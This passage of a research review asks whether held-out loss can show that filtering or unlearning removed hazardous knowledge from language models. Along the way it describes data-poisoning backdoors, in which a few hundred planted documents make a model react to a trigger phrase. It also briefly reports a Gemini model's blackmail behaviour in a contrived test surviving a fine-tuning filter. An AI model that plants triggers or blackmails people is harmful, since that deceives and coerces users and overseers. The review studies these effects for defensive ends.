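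HellaSwag is also one of the tasks on which Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.996. More recently, *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reported a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between loss and HellaSwag performance for models that send each token through only part of the network. These results are compatible with Gadre's misses, because Spearman's correlation depends only on how the models are ranked, and predicting the score of a model larger than any in the fit is harder. Someone choosing between two filters may need only the ranking, but concluding from loss that a model can no longer do the task requires predicting its score.

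The evidence since then has been mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on pretraining loss and task performance in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Loss and ability may still be related where the linear fit is poor, because the relation may be curved. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on individual tasks can level off or even get worse as models grow, while their overall loss keeps falling.

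The same paper argues that averaging loss over tokens discards useful information. A neural network trained to predict a model's scores from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores had an average error in predicted accuracy of 1.99% over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for standard curves based on loss. The standard curves were still somewhat useful, at least for ordinary models. Part of the improvement came from the earlier task scores, which researchers don't have when the models are too small to test.

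*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute instead of loss, and finds regular trends on several popular benchmarks. This method may suit a developer planning an ordinary training run. But judging whether filtering removed knowledge requires some measurement of the finished model, because a filtered model can use as much compute as the baseline and still have no medical knowledge.

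### Ability that arrives after loss has levelled off

Loss does not completely determine a model's ability, because performance can keep changing after loss has stopped changing. Researchers have long known of this in small networks trained repeatedly on simple puzzles, and call it grokking. The network fits its training examples early and only much later begins to solve new ones.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, looked for the same effect in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model with published snapshots from its pretraining. They grouped training passages by when the loss on them became low and stable, and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and kept doing so. They then paired groups with similar content. In mathematics, the model began to answer the matching questions correctly 120,000 to 485,000 training steps after the loss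 on the passages had settled. The delay was longer for passages that took longer to learn.

Grouping questions by when the model started getting them right makes the effect look sharper than it otherwise might, because each group is bound to show a jump at that point. The evidence therefore depends on how well the passages match the questions. The loss also differs somewhat from the held-out loss that removal studies use, because the passages came from OLMoE's own training data, although the model had not yet trained on some of them when their loss became low. A stable loss on selected passages also doesn't rule out further improvement on other text about the same subject.

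Still, the result is a reason to doubt that low loss always means an ability is present. If someone retrains a filtered model on beekeeping until its loss matches the baseline's, the model may have regained its fluency with beekeeping text but not its ability to diagnose a hive. The result casts less doubt on the inference that high loss means an ability is missing, because the delayed abilities appeared after the loss had become low.

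### Equal loss with different training data

Gadre and colleagues found that loss predicts average performance among models trained on the same data. Du and colleagues also kept the training text fixed, along with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the basic design of the network. A filtered model and its baseline are trained on different data, so a more basic difficulty is that these curves may not apply when comparing the two.

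Du and colleagues warn that training losses from different collections are not directly comparable, and suggest testing all models on the same public text. Filtering studies do use the same held-out text for every model, which solves that part of the problem. But even on shared test text, training data can change the relation between loss and performance. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 snapshots to compare loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For each kind of model they fitted

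loss on answers = K × (loss on text − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that training on that data could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the model's size or the training settings barely moved the curve. Replacing the usual transformer design with Mamba, which works quite differently inside, moved it only slightly. Changing the training data moved it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it a little. Two models can therefore predict the same web text equally well and still differ in how well they predict the answers to test questions.

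This doesn't apply directly to filtering studies, because they measure loss on the removed subject itself, which should track ability in that subject more closely than loss on general web text does. Chen, Huang and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they mixed general text and computer code in varying proportions, average loss no longer tracked benchmark scores well. They explain that a higher loss on code and a lower loss on general text can cancel out in the average, even though the models end up with different abilities. They then measured loss separately for each domain and trained a small neural network to predict scores from those losses. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, most predictions were within 10%. Rathi and Radford's results also support using loss on the removed subject. Filtering raised their models' loss on non-medical text only slightly, so a curve based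 on general loss would have predicted nearly normal exam scores, while medical loss correctly indicated lower ones.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025) are also more optimistic about changes in data. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, they found that curves of the kind above hold across very different training collections, including some made entirely of code and some with none. But a regular curve for each collection doesn't imply that one curve fits them all. Estimating a filtered model's ability from its loss would therefore require the curve for filtered models, and fitting that curve requires filtered models that can do at least some of the tasks.

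An example with invented numbers shows why the curve might differ. Suppose 80% of the tokens in an article on beekeeping are ordinary words and 20% are specialist ones. A small baseline has a loss of 3.0 on the ordinary words and 7.0 on the specialist ones, which averages 3.8. A large filtered model has losses of 2.5 and 9.0, which also average 3.8. If the task is to recall the signs of swarming, the small model may do better, since it has read about bees. If it is to work out what is wrong from a detailed account of a hive, the large one may. (The removal of unrelated tokens from Rathi and Radford's medical test text reduces this problem.)

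The curves are also least reliable at high losses, and a filtered model is likely to have a high loss on the removed subject. Chen, Huang and colleagues discarded every snapshot that scored near or below chance, and their straight line would predict worse-than-chance scores for models with high enough loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their curves fitted some high-loss snapshots less well. Even loss itself can be hard to predict on text unlike the training data. Gadre and colleagues' predictions of loss on code were often poor for models trained on a web collection filtered for English, though their predictions for German were reliable.

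Plotting removed-domain loss against task scores for many filtered and ordinary models would show whether both kinds fall on the same curve. Rathi and Radford tested filtered and unfiltered models at only one size, which is too few sizes to tell. Shilov and colleagues had no task scores to plot, and they deleted part of each network, which makes their models even less like the ordinary ones behind the published curves. They acknowledge that loss "may not reflect downstream task performance" and that their results do not conclusively show that a dangerous ability is gone.

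Roland and colleagues are somewhat more confident in using loss to evaluate GRAM. They call loss "a strong predictor of downstream performance", citing Gadre and colleagues and Chen, Huang and colleagues among others, but add that it "may not give a complete picture". The papers they cite support the first claim mainly for models trained on similar data. GRAM's evaluation measures loss separately for each subject, which is one lesson from the work on mixed data. Chen, Huang and colleagues also used actual task scores to interpret the losses, and GRAM's evaluation has no such step.

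## How can a high average loss hide a usable ability?

The invented beekeeping example showed that two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes. An average can also rank two models in the wrong order.

Suppose a 1,000-token passage explains how to stop a colony from swarming, and 20 of the tokens carry the decisive steps. The other 980 set the scene, link the sentences and mention things that make no difference to the outcome. Model A is 0.5 nats worse than the baseline on each of the 980 tokens and exactly as good as the baseline on the 20. Model B matches the baseline on the 980 and is 5 nats worse on each of the 20. Their average losses rise by

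Model A: (980 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.49 nats

Model B: (980 × 0 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.10 nats.

Model A has the higher loss, but it kept the decisive knowledge. If the baseline has a loss of 0.1 on each of the 20 decisive tokens, its probability of getting them all right when given the rest of the passage is e^(−2), or about 14%. Model A has the same probability, while Model B's is e^(−102), which is effectively zero. Converting the losses into compute makes the ranking by average loss look even more convincing. With a reducible loss of 1.0 for the baseline and an exponent of 0.05, the compute penalty is about 2,900 for Model A and about 7 for Model B.

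Filtering alone probably produces more models like B than like A. A model that never trained on beekeeping text can still predict common words such as "the" and "because", and its predictions are poor mainly for content specific to bees. But filtering could produce something like Model A if the retained text explained swarm control in other settings, such as a gardening column. The model would then have learned the steps but not how beekeepers usually write. Loss also depends on the author's exact words, so a model that assigns high probability to "move the old queen" has a higher loss when the article uses "relocate" instead, although the advice is the same.

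Rathi and Radford describe a related weakness in their filter. Their classifier identifies tokens related to medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove the tokens that improve medical ability. The classifier might miss some highly influential tokens because their influence is hard to trace.

Researchers knew about the averaging problem before they used loss to evaluate knowledge removal. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Paloma* that held-out text normally mixes many domains, and they built a benchmark to measure how well a model fits 546 of them. Scoring domains separately would show a model's loss on beekeeping, which an average over web text would hide. It would not separate the 20 tokens from the other 980, because they are all in the same passage.

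### Loss added by the removal method

A removal method can also raise the loss directly, by making a whole class of words less probable. Before a language model gives probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The probability of token v is

p(v) = e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_u), summed over every token u in the vocabulary,

where z is the logit. Suppose a passage about a queen laying eggs continues with "comb". The model gives "comb" a probability of 60%, all other bee words together 30%, and ordinary words 10%. If deleting some parameters lowers the logit of every bee word by 6, the probability of "comb" falls to about 1.5%, and the loss on that token rises from 0.5 to 4.2 nats. But "comb" is still twice as probable as all the other bee words combined. The model would answer a multiple-choice question with only bee words as options exactly as it did before.

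Shilov and colleagues anticipated this problem with SGTM, the method that trains a small part of the network on biology and then deletes it. They found that deletion could leave relevant tokens with extremely low probabilities, potentially worse than random guessing would give. They therefore calibrated the models before measuring most of the losses they report. Calibration adds one adjustable number, a bias, to the logit of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The rest of the network stays fixed, and the biases are trained to minimise

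loss on the removed domain + 100 × loss on the retained domain.

The factor of 100 protects the retained domain, because a bias that lowers the removed-domain loss by 1 nat is worthwhile only if it raises the retained-domain loss by less than 0.01 nat. In the beekeeping example, a bias of 6 on every bee word would completely undo the damage. Shilov and colleagues also calibrated the models trained on filtered data, including those never trained on the removed domain, so the comparison does not favour one method.

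Calibration gives each token the same bias in every context, so it can correct only a shift that is roughly the same everywhere. If deletion made bee words less probable only in passages about bees, a bias large enough to restore them there would also make them too probable in recipes and football reports, and the factor of 100 would prevent that. Some of the rise in loss would therefore remain after calibration. Whether to count it as lost knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined, since recognising when a bee word fits is part of knowing about bees.

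Some evidence suggests that ignorance does not explain all of SGTM's loss, even after calibration. On biology, the SGTM model did as badly as a baseline trained with about 1% of the compute, while the two filtered models matched baselines trained with 4% to 5%. One explanation, favourable to SGTM, is that the filtered models learned biology from passages in articles with other labels, while SGTM directed much of that learning into the part of the model it later deleted. But when Shilov and colleagues trained the models further on biology, SGTM's loss at first fell faster than that of a comparable filtered model. They take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

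Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the losses in an experiment on how much a model learns from missed examples. They trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabelled, and then deleted parameters to remove the Spanish. After deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ordinary model had lost no parameters, so any loss that deletion added would make the SGTM model seem to have learned less Spanish than it had. Shilov and colleagues skipped calibration to simplify the comparison between model sizes, and the size of the resulting error is unknown.

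### Why loss masking "privileges" loss

Filtering tokens can have a similar effect without deleting any parameters. At each position that counts toward the loss, training raises the probability of the actual next token, which lowers the probability of the others. Loss masking excludes most positions where a medical word comes next, so training rarely raises the probability of medical words and often lowers it.

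A model trained with masking still processes the masked words as context. Suppose the filter flags "queen cells" and "colony" in the sentence "When she saw queen cells, she divided the colony". Training doesn't teach the model to predict either term, but it does teach it to predict "divided" after "queen cells". The model could learn what beekeepers do about queen cells without learning to produce the term. Its loss on the term would be high, but a user who supplied the term might still get useful advice. This is why Rathi and Radford call loss "privileged" by masking. Replacing the flagged words prevents this kind of learning, but it doesn't train the model to produce them either. Rathi and Radford describe no calibration like SGTM's, so part of the 7,000-fold penalty could come from words that the model rarely produces in any context.

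In Rathi and Radford's experiments, though, the high loss seems to have hidden little medical ability. The filtered models produced medical words when a question contained them, but almost always used them wrongly, and their exam scores were near chance. Rathi and Radford also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the baseline. But probes on small models trained with token filtering were much worse than probes on the baseline at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models mainly distinguish words they have trained on from words they have not, and a model could do that without knowing any medicine.

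Unlearning can also raise loss by making a model less confident without changing which word it ranks first. If the correct word has a probability of 10% and every other word has less than 1%, the loss on that word is 2.3 nats, but software that always picks the most probable word would still get it right every time. Adding a fixed bias to each word's score would not restore the lost confidence, because the scores are too close together in every context. This is one reason to distrust very high losses after unlearning. Another is how quickly such models recover with further training.

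### Which words become harder to predict

An average could mislead in either direction, so two of the removal studies also examined losses on individual tokens. Their results look contradictory at first.

A high average loss can come from a few tokens with enormous losses while most biology text remains easy to predict. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues plotted the distribution of calibrated losses over the whole biology test set for SGTM, two kinds of filtering and the baseline. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the others did and no long tail of extreme ones, so its higher average came from a broad rise in loss.

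Roland and colleagues instead looked at where in a sentence the loss rises when GRAM's module for a subject is deleted. They took one short definition each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and shaded each token by how far its loss exceeded the baseline's. The loss rose mainly on a few specialist words. In the cybersecurity sentence, which defines a success rate for attacks on a classifier, these included "attack", "misclassify" and "instances". The loss on grammatical words and general vocabulary hardly changed. When the researchers switched the module back on, the loss on the specialist words fell almost to the baseline's.

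The same model can show both patterns. Shilov and colleagues' plot shows how many tokens have each level of loss but not which ones, so a moderate rise on a large minority of biology words would look broad. Roland and colleagues set the darkest shade by the larger increases in a filtered model, so a small rise on ordinary words would look almost white. The experiments also differed in ways that could change the pattern itself. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, while each GRAM subject made up about a quarter of a percent of the training data. SGTM also slightly raised the loss on general text.

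A model like A would also produce the broad pattern, because 98% of its tokens get moderately worse and the 2% that stay the same are too few to notice in the plot. To find out whether a usable procedure survived, someone would have to mark the decisive tokens beforehand and report their losses separately.

GRAM's pattern looks more like Model B's, as one would expect if specialist knowledge had gone. But it comes from three sentences that the researchers chose to illustrate the effect. They found the same pattern after MaxEnt, the unlearning method that trains a model towards evenly spread probabilities, and a little further training reverses most of MaxEnt's effect. A concentrated rise in loss can therefore occur whether a method has erased the knowledge or only suppressed it.

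Loss on specialist words may also be a poor guide to whether a model can give correct instructions. In the instruction "Move the old queen to a new box and leave one queen cell behind," the beekeeping term is "queen cell", but a beginner who moves the wrong queen, or leaves a dozen cells instead of one, may still end up with a swarm. Getting the step right depends on choosing "old" and "one" correctly, and both are very common English words. A definition involves few such choices, so a high loss on it can show that a model has trouble with a subject's vocabulary, but not whether it would get the steps right.

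### Articles and tasks

The test texts in these studies are mostly encyclopedia articles and research papers. A beekeeper with a failing hive needs a model to do things like give instructions in the right order, diagnose the problem from an incomplete description, or make a plan that allows for the weather and available equipment. Articles contain some of the knowledge these tasks require, but they seldom show anyone doing them.

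A high average loss on articles can come from details that don't matter to the task. An encyclopedia article on honeybees contains Latin names, dates and the names of the people who classified each species, and a model that predicts all of these badly may still give sound advice about a hive. A low loss can also overstate ability, since a model might predict a summary of bee diseases well but be unable to work out which disease a particular hive has.

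Roland and colleagues' retained text includes general papers, which control for one part of this problem, unfamiliarity with how papers look. This control works well for cybersecurity because the general and cybersecurity papers both came from arXiv, a repository of research papers. It works less well for virology because the virology papers came from a biomedical repository, and biomedical papers have their own conventions.

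Rathi and Radford's removal of unrelated tokens from their medical test text also has a weakness. They identified those tokens with the same labelling procedure that produced the training labels for their filter, so if the procedure misses a kind of word that matters to medical tasks, the filter and the test will both tend to miss it. The procedure also labels some neighbouring words, so it can capture a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". A similar test on beekeeping might keep an "old" beside "queen" but drop a "not" at the start of the sentence.

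A model can also work through several steps before it answers a question, and its loss on an article doesn't measure this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for using loss to compare the general capability of models from different companies. One drawback he lists is that loss does not directly correspond to any task people care about. He adds that reasoning in writing before answering makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.

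Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

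These figures concern general ability, and OpenAI measured the losses on its own program code, so they don't show that a filtered model would regain a removed subject through reinforcement learning. Practice at reasoning can't easily supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the task. It may help a model diagnose a problem in a hive from general knowledge of insects, but it may help much less when the answer is the permitted dose of a mite treatment. However, the filtered models in these studies had at most a brief round of further training on questions or conversations, whereas commercial models go through far more. Roland and colleagues list the effect of later training among the open questions about GRAM, since it could either strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects that pretraining created.

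### What a low loss shows

Model B is also a counterexample to the second inference, that a low loss means an ability is present. Its average loss rises by only 0.10 nats, yet it has lost every decisive step. Most tokens in most passages depend on grammar, common phrases and what the passage has already mentioned, and a model can learn to predict these from text on any subject. If Roland and colleagues are right that small models improve mainly by learning such general patterns, a small model's loss on a subject will stay close to the baseline's whether or not it has learned the subject.

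One prompt from the children's stories describes a boy at a holiday celebration with only ten minutes left to light his fireworks. In the baseline's continuation, time was running out. GRAM, with its module for deadline stories deleted, wrote about the boy setting up a firework in his yard while his friends watched, and the filtered model had him bake cookies with a friend. These stories were about as coherent as the baseline's, and the loss on deadline stories was only slightly higher, but the deadline had disappeared, as the aliens had in the earlier example.

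Rathi and Radford give a comparable example from medicine, in a model trained with document filtering, the milder of their methods. They asked how adults usually get botulism, a rare form of food poisoning. The baseline correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model replied in the same style but attributed the illness to *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria*, which cause other illnesses. Its answer used the vocabulary of food safety without the fact the question asked for. One answer can't show how often this happened, but it does show that the fact that makes a fluent paragraph useful may affect only a few of its words.

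The same problem affects claims that a removal method did no harm. Researchers usually support these claims by showing that loss on the retained domain rose only slightly, but Model B also shows only a slight rise. If a virology filter also removed the few facts a vet needs to recognise a common cattle disease, the average loss on veterinary text might barely change.

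## Can a model learn a dangerous ability from a few missed examples or from related text?

Every filter lets some of its target text through, and in a very large collection even a small miss rate leaves a lot of text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of training text and 0.1% of it, or 10 billion tokens, is about beekeeping. A filter's recall is the share of the target text that it catches, so

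missed tokens = total tokens × share on the subject × (1 − recall).

At 99% recall, the model still trains on 100 million tokens about beekeeping. If a thick textbook has 300,000 tokens, that is more than 300 textbooks. It is also two and a half times the amount of virology text (40 million tokens) that GRAM's unfiltered 800-million-parameter baseline trained on. If the developer's collection grows tenfold, recall has to rise to 99.9% to keep the missed text at 100 million tokens.

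Published classifiers tend to be less accurate than this. For the filtering study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, Anthropic scanned its training text with a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged text that really is on the subject. If recall and precision were both 0.94, the classifier would miss 6% of its target, or 600 million tokens in the beekeeping example. A classifier based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but needed too much computing to scan the whole collection.

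A developer can raise recall by flagging more text, but when a subject is rare, most of the extra text is harmless. A filter that catches 99% of the beekeeping text and wrongly flags 1% of everything else removes about 100 billion harmless tokens along with 9.9 billion about beekeeping, so its precision is 9%. Shilov and colleagues cite the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which had 44% precision at 98% recall and led to the removal of more than 8% of the training data. But losing harmless text may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues, who built that classifier, were surprised by how little filtering affected unrelated knowledge, even when their blocklist removed about a tenth of the training data.

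Counting the tokens a classifier missed doesn't show what a model learns from them. Many may come from passing mentions that teach very little. Others may come from plain-language explanations that the classifier missed because they use no technical terms, and these explanations could teach more than a typical research paper.

### Training with wrong or missing labels

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of classifier errors by adding more of them. The labels from their best medical classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped a random share r of the classifier's labels, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, which gives

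error rate = 0.89 × r + 0.11 × (1 − r).

Flipping a tenth of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, trained at each noise level, the compute penalty fell roughly as a power law as the error rate rose. Adding a few errors made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but made little difference when it was already high.

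This result shows that filtering is sensitive to errors, so a developer can't assume that a filter with slightly lower recall will be only slightly worse. But the 7,000-fold penalty on medical text came from a classifier that misclassified about one token in nine, so a filter doesn't have to be nearly perfect to have a large effect on loss.

Random flips also differ from a real filter's errors. They expose isolated words throughout the medical text, whereas a real classifier may miss an entire page because of how it is written. A model can learn the steps of a procedure in order from an intact page, but probably not from the same number of scattered words.

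Rathi and Radford also tested whether a developer could compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively. In large enough models, removing more text gave a better trade-off between high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, although performance on everything else suffered somewhat. They explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text, and that large models learn efficiently enough to manage with what remains. But a model that can learn biology from so little text may also be able to learn medicine from the few passages the filter missed.

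Shilov and colleagues tested how well SGTM, which deletes a designated part of the network after training, works when some labels are missing. They trained models on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the domain to remove. They left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled and compared SGTM with a filter that removed only the labelled ones. As that share grew, loss on Spanish fell quickly for the filtered model, even when the filter missed only a few stories, and much more slowly for SGTM. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. However, SGTM learned English more slowly, and its final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

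To measure how much Spanish the rest of the network had learned, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating Spanish tokens to Spanish loss, on which they could look up SGTM's result. They define

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training).

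In the run described earlier, 144 million unlabelled tokens had only as much effect as 965,000 would in normal training, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from any text the filter misses. With SGTM, leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

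If leakage were also 0.7% for the 100 million missed tokens about beekeeping, the model would learn about as much as it would from two or three textbooks. It would probably learn more than that. The losses are uncalibrated, so the true leakage is likely higher. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words, while a dangerous branch of biology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless branches.

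Roland and colleagues ran a harder test on GRAM, which has a deletable module for each subject. They used real specialist text and removed half of all labels. The filter treated unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model trained on about half of the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. When a batch had no label, they switched on every GRAM module and let the whole network learn from it. With all modules deleted, the 400-million-parameter GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

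GRAM's advantage was much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.01. But to get good results, Roland and colleagues had to redesign the network, shrinking each module from a tenth to about an eightieth of the width of the baseline's feed-forward block. They measured only loss, not whether the altered model could do any specialist task.

### Absorption

The proposed explanation for both results is absorption, in which unlabelled text on a subject mainly changes the parameters already designated for that subject. Ordinary training could produce this effect in two ways.

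One explanation depends on which neurons are active. In a feed-forward layer, the gradient for a weight is the activity of the neuron feeding into it multiplied by the error signal coming back from the prediction. If the designated neurons respond strongly to Spanish and the others don't, a new Spanish story changes the designated neurons' weights most, whether or not the story is labeled.

The other is that less error is left to correct. For the score of the correct next token, the error signal is the probability the model gave to that token minus 1. If the designated neurons have raised the probability of the right Spanish word from 0.1 to 0.9, the signal shrinks from −0.9 to −0.1. The rest of the network then learns little from that word, because the whole model already predicts it well.

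Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a finished SGTM model. They ran Spanish and English test stories through it without labels and measured the size of the gradients relative to that of the parameters. In the designated parameters, Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients than English stories, as absorption predicts. But in the rest of the network, the two languages produced relative gradients of similar size, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, and leave this for future work.

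The model in that test had trained on correct labels throughout, so its designated parameters were already good at Spanish. Early in training, no part of the network has specialised yet, so nothing can absorb unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues also treat absorption as a hypothesis and write that they don't know whether direct investigation would support it.

Absorption may also be weakest for the passages that a real classifier fails to label. In the experiments on Spanish and on the four specialist subjects, the researchers removed labels at random, so the unlabelled text closely resembled the labelled text. A real classifier tends to miss text that looks least like the examples it learned from. An old farm diary that never uses a beekeeping term might get past the classifier and also fail to activate the beekeeping neurons, so less of its content would be absorbed.

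The Wikipedia experiment is some evidence against this worry, because its labels came from a real classifier. SGTM had a higher loss on biology than a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science, but a lower loss on the other three subjects. It therefore seems to have kept some knowledge of those subjects while learning less biology from them, although part of its extra loss on biology was probably superficial.

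### How a few hundred documents can change a model

Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training text to change a model's behaviour, shows that a small number of documents can be enough. This suggests that a few missed documents could affect a model even among trillions of tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish, then tested whether the models produced gibberish after the phrase. No model did with 100 planted documents, but models of every size did with 250, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

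The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The beekeeping filter with 99% recall missed 0.001% of a much larger training text, which is about six times the share and 240 times as many tokens. In a second experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training text, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples the model had trained on, not on their share.

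An ordinary measurement of loss would not detect either change, because held-out text doesn't contain the trigger phrase. Even if the phrase and the gibberish were as common in the held-out text as in the training text, a change of 10 nats on 0.00016% of the tokens would move the average loss by only 0.000016 nats.

Averages over a removed subject have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose a filtered model learns one beekeeping technique from a handful of missed pages, and one in 10,000 tokens of the beekeeping test text depends on that technique. If the loss on those tokens falls from 8 nats to 0.5, the average falls by 0.00075 nats. If the filtered model's reducible loss was 1.56 before this change, the baseline's is 1.00, and the exponent is 0.05, the compute penalty would drop from about 7,300 to about 7,200. That drop is too small to notice, even though the model could now use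 the technique.

Shilov and colleagues cite the poisoning result as a reason to expect that larger models will need more accurate filters. The result supports that conclusion only if models learn from missed examples of a technical subject the same way they learn from planted examples of a trigger, and there are good reasons to think they often don't.

Responding to a trigger is much simpler than acquiring a technical skill. The model only needs to learn when to write German or random tokens, not how, and every planted document teaches that same connection. Someone learning to manage a hive has to learn hundreds of different facts and how they fit together. A few hundred missed pages about beekeeping might mention each fact only once or twice, in different words and with occasional mistakes. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data, and Anthropic writes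 in its summary of the study that it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Language models also usually need to encounter a rare fact many times before they can recall it reliably. The poisoning experiments are consistent with this, since 100 documents written only to teach one very simple connection failed to teach it. The comparison isn't exact, because the planted text had to override the model's normal habit of continuing sensibly, while a missed page about bees has little to override. Still, a fact that appears on only three missed pages may well leave no usable trace. Souly and colleagues also found that the language-switching response gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text, so something learned from a few early examples can fade.

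Results from real filters support the same reply. O'Brien and colleagues' preferred setup, which they call the weak filter, used only the blocklist on the first 500 billion tokens. In the last 50 billion, it kept documents with blocked terms if a classifier judged them harmless. The filter must have missed some relevant text, but not enough to teach the 6.9-billion-parameter models to answer questions about hazardous biology, since they still scored near chance.

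### Learning from text that no filter would flag

Even a filter with perfect recall would leave text that carries information about the subject without being about it. A model might learn from such text in several ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

In the simplest case, a harmless document contains a fragment of the subject, like the scattered phrases that taught GPT-2 some French. A filter that sorts whole documents by language would usually keep an English page with one French phrase in it, though a token filter could catch the phrase. But users could get only basic French from GPT-2, so the example doesn't show that fragments can teach a model a subject well.

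In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a harder case, in which a model had to combine hints from many training examples to infer a fact that no document stated. They gave GPT-3.5 further training on distances between well-known cities and "City 50337", which was really Paris. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances. No example named Paris or France. Afterwards, the model could often say which city it was, what country it was in and what people ate there, with no written reasoning and none of the distances in the prompt.

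In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function connecting them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. This kind of learning is hard to monitor because someone reading the training examples one by one would not find the fact that the model inferred.

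The experiment made the task easier for the model in two ways. The model trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden place, all in nearly the same form, whereas hints about a removed subject would be sparse and mixed with other text. It had also already learned a great deal about Paris. Training connected a new name to that knowledge, which is a much smaller step than reconstructing a subject the model has never trained on. Even so, the method was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complex patterns, and it failed completely on some functions.

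*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to a different kind of inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training documents to interpret examples it trains on later. It also reviews evidence that models absorb more from sources whose statements agree with the rest of their training text. This tendency might help a model pick out the few trustworthy hints about a subject in a filtered collection, but no experiment on filtering has tested this.

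Some of the clearest examples of a trait surviving a filter come from fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) examines traits that models pick up in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. One was date confusion, in which Gemini 3 Flash expressed doubt that it was really 2026 when given documents from that year. The researchers trained the underlying Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by different "teacher" models. Date confusion persisted when the answers came from another Gemini model and largely disappeared when they came from other companies' models.

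They then looked at the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with answers from another model removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts, as a filter would, had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, using 540 prompts that involved role-play. The remaining answers apparently carried enough of the trait to bring it back, though the researchers don't know how. Of the seven explanations they consider, the most mundane is that mild forms of the behaviour remain in examples that look innocent. Another is that the model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would write them, and takes on that assistant's other habits.

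This is a reason not to assume that a behaviour comes only from the examples that display it most obviously, but it is much weaker evidence about technical knowledge. Doubting the date is a general tendency that thousands of answers can faintly reflect, while the number of days a queen bee takes to develop is a specific fact that a text either helps a model predict or doesn't. Ordinary pretraining had also already given the underlying Gemini model everything it needed to produce the behaviour.

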